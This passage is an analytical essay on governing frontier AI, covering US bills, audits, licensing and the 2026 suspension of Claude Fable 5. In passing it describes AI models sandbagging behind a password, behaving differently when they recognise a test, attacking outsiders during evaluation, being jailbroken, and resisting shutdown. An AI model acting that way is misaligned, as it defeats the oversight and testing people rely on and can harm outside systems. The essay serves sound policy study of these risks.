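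The federal bill is still changing. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote it with Jay Obernolte, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, add that the revision would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In September he was still hoping for a November committee hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

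Whistleblower protection may have been dropped after the June discussion draft. That draft included it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. None of the nine sections described in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill protects employees who speak up. Such protection matters in a system built on self-reporting because staff may be the only people who know that a report is missing.

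### Following the plan and having a good plan

Suppose that the framework for Model V, the invented model from earlier, promises to restrict access if the model can hack into a well-defended bank without human help. Testers find that it can't, although it is very good at finding flaws in ordinary software. The company therefore sells access, and criminals use the model against hospitals. An auditor who compared the company's conduct with its framework would find no fault, even though the framework was inadequate because it set the threshold too high.

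ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that this gap exists across the whole field, and that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This describes the American state laws fairly but fits the AI Act less well, since the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and lets the AI Office find that they have not done enough. But under the code of practice, developers still propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the strength of the requirement depends heavily on whether the AI Office is willing and able to challenge those criteria.

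| Rule or proposal | Who checks that the developer follows its plan | Who judges whether the plan is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, who can sue | No required outside judge |
| New York's RAISE Act | The attorney general, with a new state office that receives reports | No required outside judge |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An independent auditor every year, from 2028 | No required outside judge |
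| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office | The AI Office, with help from outside evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An independent auditor every year | A licensed verifier, for very large developers only |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, later joined by private ones | The government, permanently |

The FRONTIER Act's test for adequacy is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, a model passes when

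B > p × L.

If analysts expect Model V to bring $30 billion in benefits and the worst plausible attack to do $1 trillion in damage, the model passes as long as the probability of that attack is below 3 per cent. Many people would consider a 2 per cent chance of such an attack far too high, whatever the benefits. The test also compares total benefits with total expected damage, so a model with large enough benefits could pass even if the developer had left out a cheap safeguard that would have halved the risk. A stricter rule would require every further safeguard that was worth its cost.

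Nobody can estimate p with much confidence either. One verifier might put it at 1 per cent and pass Model V, while another might put it at 5 per cent and fail it. Because the developer hires the verifier, it could choose one who is likely to give a low estimate.

### Principles first, rules later

The law could settle such disputes by specifying exactly what a framework must contain, but Schuett and colleagues advise against doing this too soon. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date and encourage companies to follow the letter of a rule rather than its purpose. Broad principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which practices reduce risk, but they take more work to enforce because someone has to judge each case.

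Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with principles only if regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them and governments urgently build up their own expertise. They also treat the choice between principles and detailed rules as a matter of degree that can vary between practices. For instance, a rule about protecting model weights could be quite detailed from the start, while a rule about testing for deception stays general.

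Besides the assumptions about developers' expertise and incentives mentioned earlier, Schuett and colleagues base their argument on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They also think regulators have limited expertise and information but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

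The assumption about regulators' judgement is the most open to doubt. An official who can't specify in advance a good test for hacking ability may also struggle to tell whether a company's test is good. Judging is still plausibly easier than prescribing, since an official can compare several developers' plans and ask the developer with the weakest plan why it does less than the others. But California and New York adopted the principles without requiring the close outside judgement that Schuett and colleagues thought should accompany them.

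Both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's August 2026 blueprint include a way to turn principles into rules, and ARI's is more developed. Under the blueprint, a regulator would review its minimum standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' published practices, independent research and the findings of earlier examinations. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle.

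### How ARI would examine developers

ARI's framework requirements cover five risk domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence campaigns
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each risk, the developer must explain how it tests, why those tests are sufficient, which results would require it to act, and when it would notify the government. A named officer is responsible for the framework.

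Government evaluation teams would then test the models, and a standing government oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine how each company behaves. ARI wants both because they catch different failures. Testers can find that Model V has passed a danger threshold without the company responding, while an examiner who reads the company's records can find that nobody ran the test. An incident report or a whistleblower could also prompt an extra examination at any time.

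In the first phase the government does all of this itself, because there is no healthy market of private verifiers. Government examiners would decide whether Model V's developer had followed its cyber plan and whether a threshold based on breaking into banks was good enough.

The second phase would begin in a domain only once a designated official certifies, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited verifiers are available. If cyber capability reached this phase first, Model V's developer would choose one of these verifiers to check its compliance with the cyber plan, and the government would also do its own examination. The government alone would still examine the other four domains.

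Phase three would replace the government's regular compliance examination with a second private one. The developer would pick one verifier and the government would assign the other, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. The government would still do some examinations in every domain so that its staff kept their skills and could repeat a verifier's work. It would always make the judgement of adequacy itself, which also determines what the next set of standards should require.

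The scheme needs many examiners. Phase three requires 50 private examinations per cycle with five developers and five domains, and 100 with ten developers. ARI thinks the government can keep enough deep expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously on its own. Yet the first phase requires it to do so, perhaps for years. ARI proposes dedicated funding and special hiring powers, perhaps those of a national laboratory. Whether Congress would provide these and whether experts would take the jobs are harder questions than any about the design of the phases.

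### What auditors can see

An auditor who can only send questions to a finished model will learn little about how its developer works. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also be able to examine a model's internal workings and read about its training data and the developer's own tests. An auditor with access to the weights can retrain a copy of the model to see whether its safeguards are easy to remove. The developer's records let an auditor check whether the company ran the tests it described and whether it left out bad results.

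The FRONTIER Act would give auditors legal access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, but a developer could require them to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets from rivals and foreign spies, but they could also prevent an auditor from keeping the evidence behind an unwelcome finding. The rules for licensed verifiers limit developers more tightly, because security measures must be narrowly tailored and the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access.

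The scope of an audit can matter as much as the auditor's access. METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not cover the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings. A licensed verifier under the federal bill would have a continuing duty to assess how the company monitors risk, including risk from internal use. It could ask for the earlier alerts, but only if it knew there was something to ask for.

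Evidence from existing AI audits is discouraging. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission yearly bias audits and publish the results. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. This is less of a problem for frontier laws, since they cover a few well-known companies and the FRONTIER Act would require a public list of the large ones.

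### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A better test of audit quality comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run there with the state regulator. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent.

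For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also rewarded auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Most of the changes were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

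ARI's safeguards closely resemble the Gujarat reforms. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, the government would assign one of the two verifiers in the final phase, and government examiners could repeat private verifiers' work. ARI would also rotate examiners, restrict their moves to and from the companies they examine, and cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap would be hard to set in such a small industry. A verifier whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20 per cent of its revenue from each, so any lower cap would force it to find other business.

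The FRONTIER Act is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, because developers would hire their own auditors and verifiers. The bill forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. For licensed verifiers, the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, which could in principle require verifiers to be assigned by lot or paid from a central fund.

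In Gujarat, a second engineer could also take a reading from the same chimney and compare it with the first. No frontier regulator has that advantage. Two competent, careful and honest examiners may disagree about whether Model V's safeguards are adequate, so repeat examinations would expose a lazy auditor more reliably than a lenient one.

### After a bad finding

Suppose a licensed verifier concludes that Model V's cyber threshold is too high. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary on the same day. Within 14 days, the developer must tell the verifier in writing what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and must publish the verifier's report with sensitive material removed.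 The next regular report could be six months away, although the Under Secretary can order another assessment sooner.

The bill sets penalties for refusing access, missing these deadlines or misrepresenting the findings. It doesn't clearly penalise a developer that answers on time but declines to make the change. If the verifier believes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may issue an emergency order. This part of the bill gives the government few options between a published criticism and an emergency order.

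Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted independent verification more than any other group, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more tools for making companies fix weaknesses early. Publishing a verifier's finding that a safeguard is inadequate may still have some effect, since insurers, large customers and courts could read it. The Under Secretary might also turn a repeated criticism into a minimum requirement for frameworks. Under ARI's blueprint the consequence is more direct, because the regulator can penalise a developer whose framework falls below the standards in force.

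### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would have independent verification organizations judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. California legislators had already considered a version of this idea in SB 813. As introduced in 2025, that bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over harm from their models. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, addressed the narrower problem of who may call themselves an AI auditor. It would require auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct.

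Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that private bodies can keep up with the technology better than a statute can. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. Fathom's case is that verifiers would compete to improve their methods while the government held all of them to one public standard. They could also pay salaries that a government agency can't. (Regulatory markets, which extend this idea to a wider range of risks, come up again with rules on outcomes.)

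But verifiers can compete for customers on leniency as well as quality. The bill's main safeguard against this is the threat of losing a licence. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. It might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness, so that they could show after a disaster that they had identified the cause, and developers may not know which of the many recommendations matter.

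Lawsuits would put almost no pressure on licensed verifiers to be careful, because the bill makes them immune from claims over catastrophic harm from models they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence, so carelessness alone would not make a verifier liable. Immunity would help attract companies into a new and risky business, since few insurers would cover a share of a trillion-dollar loss. ARI accepts limited protection while the government is examining the same domain, but would reduce it once the public depends mainly on private examiners. That seems better, because a careless verifier does the most damage when nobody else is checking.

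Verifiers may also take a long time to appear. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would have been due at the end of June. Very large developers would have had to hire a verifier within a year of the first licence being granted to one with room for clients, and that deadline would probably not have fallen before the second half of 2028. If no qualified verifier had ever applied, the duty would never have begun, and the annual compliance audit would have been the only regular outside check. ARI designed its scheme to work even if no market for verifiers emerges.

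Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubted in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that such schemes were feasible. They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned that each could be badly matched to the harm that prompted it, or could require something technically or institutionally impossible. Audits need agreed standards and people qualified to apply them, and AI had too few of either. Developers and government institutes have since gained experience testing for cyber and biological risks, which has helped somewhat. Their doubt still looks justified for loss of control. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't agree on whether similar breaches were failures of alignment or of operations, and an auditor would have needed to know which they were to decide what to inspect.

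### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Some developers have volunteered for outside checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if its rivals did not. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator who works inside a company could see problems that a yearly audit would miss. At OpenAI, an evaluator might have recognised the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack and questioned the decision to continue the evaluation. They would have needed the right to see internal alerts and the freedom to report concerns outside the company. ARI's standing examiners would have similar access, but with a legal right to be there. Without that right, a developer can ask the evaluators it invited to leave, and it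 is most likely to want to when they have found something serious.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It could bring auditors into companies sooner than any statute would. But if a signatory chose a friendly auditor or ignored a critical one, the government could not penalize it under the accord.

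### When developers weaken their own rules

Developers can change safety rules they set for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which began in 2023 and became a model for other companies' frameworks, included a pledge to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Semafor* and *Transformer* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

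Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company stopped while less careful competitors continued, the competitors would set the pace of development and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic also argued that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without governments or the rest of the industry.

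The argument about competition is reasonable. A pause by one developer might achieve little, and a company that admits it won't keep a promise is more honest than one that keeps it only on paper. But the original pledge was supposed to hold under commercial pressure, and its failure to do so shows how little it could guarantee. ARI claims that all three leading American developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over two years, with no external standard to stop them.

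Under SB 53, a large developer can similarly weaken the framework that the law requires if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act has the same 30-day rule, but a very large developer's verifier would also have to report within seven days of deciding that its earlier approval no longer held.

Making frameworks enforceable may encourage companies to write weaker ones. If breaking a promise can cost a company $1 million a day and leaving it out costs nothing, its lawyers will advise it to promise less and use vaguer words. An annual compliance audit adds to this incentive, because a vague framework is easier to comply with. A government that wants to enforce companies' frameworks therefore needs to set minimum requirements for their contents.

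Under ARI's scheme, the regulator could replace a technical requirement with a better or cheaper one, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. This would stop companies from backsliding together, but it would also make mistakes hard to correct. If the regulator set an excessive margin in 2027, when little was known, that margin would stay in place unless Congress changed the law or let the whole scheme lapse after nine years. The rule might be less strict in practice, because nobody has a reliable way to measure a frontier model's margin of safety, and a regulator under pressure could claim that a weaker requirement was just as safe.

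A common minimum would address part of Anthropic's complaint. A company that must stop until its safeguards are adequate loses less ground to its American competitors if they face the same requirement, but it could still lose ground to developers abroad.

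## Should a government be able to block a model's training or release?

Safety frameworks and audits let the developer decide whether to train or release a model, even if a bad decision later brings a penalty. A licensing requirement gives that decision to the government. It also keeps the model off the market when officials are slow or unsure, whereas a model goes on sale by default if the regulator can only impose penalties.

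Licensing had prominent supporters early in the debate. In 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI supported licensing requirements, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, called for licensing in his own testimony. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime the same year. The Trump administration has long opposed licensing, but in June 2026 it forced one of the most capable models off the market without a licensing law.

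### Permission to train and permission to release

A government could require permission before training, before release, or at both stages. A training licence can address theft and internal use, because both become possible as soon as the model exists. But the official has no model to test at that point and must rely on the developer's predictions. (A compute cap avoids this difficulty by refusing every run above a certain size, whatever the model would be like.)

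An official who decides on release can test the finished model, so a release licence rests on better evidence than a training licence. It covers fewer risks, however, because the company's engineers may have used the model for months before the official decides, and a thief may have copied it.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme that requires licences for both training and release, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. An imagined federal agency would cover models that developers plan to train with more than 10^26 operations, and could also include models slightly below that line. It might well cover Model V, the invented model with 9 × 10^25 operations.

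Before training Model V, its developer would submit an application describing the model's design and data, its timetable, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. The developer would also predict the model's capabilities at several points during training, and a board of agency officials and outside experts would check these predictions with particular care. The developer would have to pay for unnecessary security if it predicted too much ability, and would risk a pause if it predicted too little. For example, if Model V matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly, the board could stop the run.

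During training, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of requirements for the finished model, called the certification basis, and on experiments to test each one. The FAA's requirements are specific. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 extra conditions because of its unusual design. A requirement for Model V might be that it almost never writes a working exploit for a stranger, even when testers use the most effective known ways around its safeguards. The developer would run the experiments. The agency would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the experiments, and it could keep that sample secret. Independent audits could supply further evidence.

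If Model V met every requirement, the agency would issue a licence listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. If the model failed the exploit test, the developer could retrain it and repeat many of the tests. The developer could also ask for a narrower licence, perhaps to sell only to security teams whose identity it had checked.

**Monitoring and withdrawal.** After release, the developer would report incidents, tell the agency before fine-tuning the model to fix a problem, and retest it as new techniques appeared. Inspectors could visit, and the agency could fine the developer or suspend or revoke its licence. A break-in at hospitals would probably lead to at least a suspension, but that would not help the hospitals already affected.

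*Certified Safe* calls secret deployment a "deep" problem for its own scheme, meaning that the scheme can't work without much more research. A developer could copy the model after a supervised training run and let its engineers use it without permission. It could also submit one model for testing and sell another, or train a model to act less capable unless the user enters a password. Volkswagen similarly programmed 11 million cars to reduce their emissions only during laboratory tests. An employee who ignored his supervisors' instructions finally told regulators, which is why the proposal includes strong protection for whistleblowers.

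### Drugs, aircraft and where the comparison fails

American drug licensing grew out of a mass poisoning in 1937. A company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine, but more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and also required evidence that drugs worked.

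Aviation also has an impressive record. According to *Certified Safe*, as of 2024 American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Approval before sale is only one reason, since pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control matter too. But both industries show that companies can keep producing valuable and complicated products under a licensing regime.

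Licensing also gives a company a reason to produce safety evidence that it might otherwise never collect. The 1937 medicine shows why this can matter, because an outside laboratory found the poison as soon as it tested for toxicity. However, chemists already knew how to run that test, and nobody has a comparable one for whether a frontier model will deceive its operators.

Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell compared AI regulation with the FDA's approval of drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They note that drug companies depend on steadily releasing new products, so even a profitable company has good reason to behave well towards the agency that must approve the next one. This should also apply to frontier developers, whose models go out of date even faster than drugs. *Certified Safe* draws on their work for both sides of the argument.

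But they see an "inapposite mapping between the world of AI and the world of large samples". The FDA has more than a century of experience with harmful drugs and can require trials on thousands of patients, so it can estimate how often a drug will cause, say, heart problems. The FAA can require that the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch be no higher than 0.0001. No one can make a comparable estimate for a frontier model, because there are few such models and none has yet caused the kind of disaster regulators most fear.

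Regulators would also have difficulty knowing what to test for. Carpenter and Ezell warn of the "Lucretius problem", in which people set standards as if future harms could not be much worse than, or very different from, past ones. A regulator in early 2026 might have required many tests of what customers could do with a model but none of whether the model would attack outsiders while being evaluated. Carpenter and Ezell also worry that companies could supply unreliable evidence and that the number of companies to regulate could become unmanageable.

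An agency could partly make up for the lack of experience by running a model through very large numbers of simulated situations. This helps only if the model behaves in simulations as it would outside them, and a model that recognises a test may not. The agency could also require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which doesn't depend on knowing an exact probability.

### What an imperfect test would block

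An invented example shows what these problems could mean in practice. Of 100 models that apply for a release licence, 2 are dangerous. The agency's test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Safe models | 9.8 | 88.2 | 98 |
| Total | 11.4 | 88.6 | 100 |

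The agency blocks about 11 models, and fewer than 2 of them are dangerous. The test is fairly good, but safe models are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the blocks. If each blocked model waits three months for further review, the delays to safe models total about 29 months, or 18 months for every dangerous model the agency stops.

The test still does a lot of good. Without it, 2 per cent of released models would be dangerous, and with it fewer than 0.5 per cent are. Whether this is worth the delay depends on the costs. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and D the cost of wrongly blocking a safe one. Then the test is worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of running it, if

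1.6 × L > 9.8 × D,

which means that L must be at least about six times D. If a wrongful delay costs $1 billion, a dangerous model would have to do more than about $6 billion in damage. A major attack on a power grid or a pandemic could easily do that. But if only 1 model in 1,000 were dangerous, L would have to be about 125 times D. Disagreement about licensing is therefore often disagreement about how common dangerous models are, which is the number nobody knows.

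A stricter test would also block more safe models. If a new version caught 95 per cent of dangerous models but flagged 30 per cent of safe ones, it would block about 31 models. Compared with the original, it would stop 0.3 more dangerous models and almost 20 more safe ones. A better approach might be to give models flagged by the original test a second test. If the second test had the same error rates as the original and its mistakes were unrelated, only about 2 models would remain blocked, more than half of them dangerous. But the two tests together would miss 0.7 dangerous models instead of 0.4, and similar tests will probably make many of the same mistakes.

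Repeated applications would also make a dangerous model more likely to pass. Such a model has a 20 per cent chance of passing the original test on a single attempt. If the developer can apply three times without changing the model, and chance affects each result independently, the model has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once. The agency would have to count failed attempts and ask what had changed since the last one.

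Failing to block a dangerous model matters most if the developer publishes its weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so the agency cannot undo its approval and should require stronger evidence of safety before granting it.

A real agency would not know its error rates this precisely. It could count the models it blocked, but it might never learn which of them would have caused harm. It would also hear far more complaints about delays than thanks for preventing disasters, which could make it more lenient until something went badly wrong.

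### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government was in dispute with Anthropic before it blocked the company's models. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after the company insisted that the military not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* also reports that Anthropic had withheld an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from the public. Anthropic said the model could find severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected organisations.

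On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, which the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered". A developer could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before a wider release, which would start with trusted partners that the developer and the government chose together. Participation was voluntary for developers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

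A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had more safeguards. When it detected a risky request about hacking or biology, it passed the request to a less capable model.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either of two models. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The letter cited laws on exporting civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence.

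CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. But the letter did cover foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for all customers, which it did that night. Its other models stayed available.

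Officials gave their reasons mostly through the press. They feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 (get around its safeguards) and use its full hacking ability. One official told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also attributed the controls to the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release.

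Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had provided only verbal evidence of one jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

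The company also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing. In the earlier example, such a rule would catch every dangerous model by flagging all 100. This is a good argument against the rule, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe, because a narrow jailbreak can be an early sign of a more serious one. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

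The two sides began meeting, and in the last full week of June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, lists what the company undertook to do:

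- let federal authorities test its frontier models before release
- assign its own research teams to the government's security concerns
- work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them

Anthropic announced these commitments itself, so it's unclear how far the government demanded them. The first closely resembles the voluntary scheme in the 2 June order. Anthropic had lost its best models for more than two weeks and had a stock-market listing ahead, so it may have felt it had little choice about taking part in the scheme.

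### Licensing without a statute

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government wanted to block the model for everyone and used export law because it had no direct way to do so. The result was an arbitrary licensing regime that acted only after release. It had no formal test or agreed threshold for danger, and customers lost a service they had already begun to use. The earlier quarrel also made it hard to tell whether officials were protecting the public or punishing a company they disliked.

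The disclaimer in the executive order did not prevent this, because it said only that the order itself created no power to license, and Lutnick relied on other laws. The government could presumably use those laws to do the same to another company.

The government had reasons to act quickly. Its request for a voluntary pause had failed, and if officials sincerely believed that a foreign intelligence service could soon use Fable 5 against American systems, waiting for Congress would have made no sense. But the directive was poorly suited to that fear. It required a licence for a foreign-born engineer in California but not for an American criminal, and it kept the model from both only because Anthropic shut the service down completely.

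Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Transformer's position is close to this, so the disagreement in June was mostly about who decides, on what evidence and with what right of appeal.

ARI claimed in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but it gave no examples and cited no source. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is well documented, but it is a single episode that began after the models were already on sale, so it can't show that the government was regularly preventing releases. The claim is unproven but could be true, since a developer that delayed a launch after a private call from an official might never say so. The difficulty of checking it is a reason to require officials to put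 such requests in writing.

### Emergency orders, shutdowns and bans

A government can have the power to stop a model without licensing every release. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier developers, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes this power and several competing proposals. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, Fable 5 would probably not have met that standard, but officials may have had evidence they didn't share with the company.

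ARI would put tighter limits on emergency orders. Only senior officials in offices named by the statute could issue one, and only after receiving technical advice. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only up to a fixed time limit. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

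Under this rule, the directive of 12 June would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court. The verbal evidence that Anthropic described would probably not have been enough for a judge. The actual restrictions lasted more than two weeks, and the government never had to defend them in court. A 72-hour limit is also risky, because officials may need longer to understand a new danger. The extension during the court's review partly addresses this risk.

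ARI's blueprint would also require developers to state in their safety frameworks when they would stop. If someone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment should halt until the dispute was resolved. This could delay models far more often than emergency orders would, unless there are limits on who can raise a dispute and how long it can last. A statute would need to set a deadline for these halts too.

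Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has a narrower purpose: it would require the organisations it covers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Anthropic's response in June shows that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, so the bill would help most with systems that are harder to stop, such as agents running in many places at once. But the Secretary could not use this power to prevent a first catastrophe, because it would apply only after one had begun.

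Bans go furthest, because the legislature decides in advance that nobody may build or release certain systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. It would also create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

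The scope of these bans depends heavily on their definitions. The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence by criteria that include being able to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Models already speed up some AI research, and several broke into real systems in 2026. If meeting one criterion were enough, the bill would ban models that companies sell today. If a system had to meet all of them, developers might not learn that they had built a superintelligence until it resisted being shut down.

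A clear advantage of a ban over licensing is that no official has to judge whether a particular superintelligent system is safe. That appeals to people who think no test could ever justify releasing one. But the country would also lose the benefits of such systems, and developers elsewhere might continue unless their governments also banned them. A temporary pause is easier to defend if its end depends on something specific. The Sanders-Casar pause would end when Congress created an agency, which it could do quickly without anyone having solved the technical problems, or delay for years for unrelated reasons.

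| Power | Who decides | What sets it off | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences in *Certified Safe* | A new agency and its board | Every model planned above 10^26 operations | Training and release |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use |
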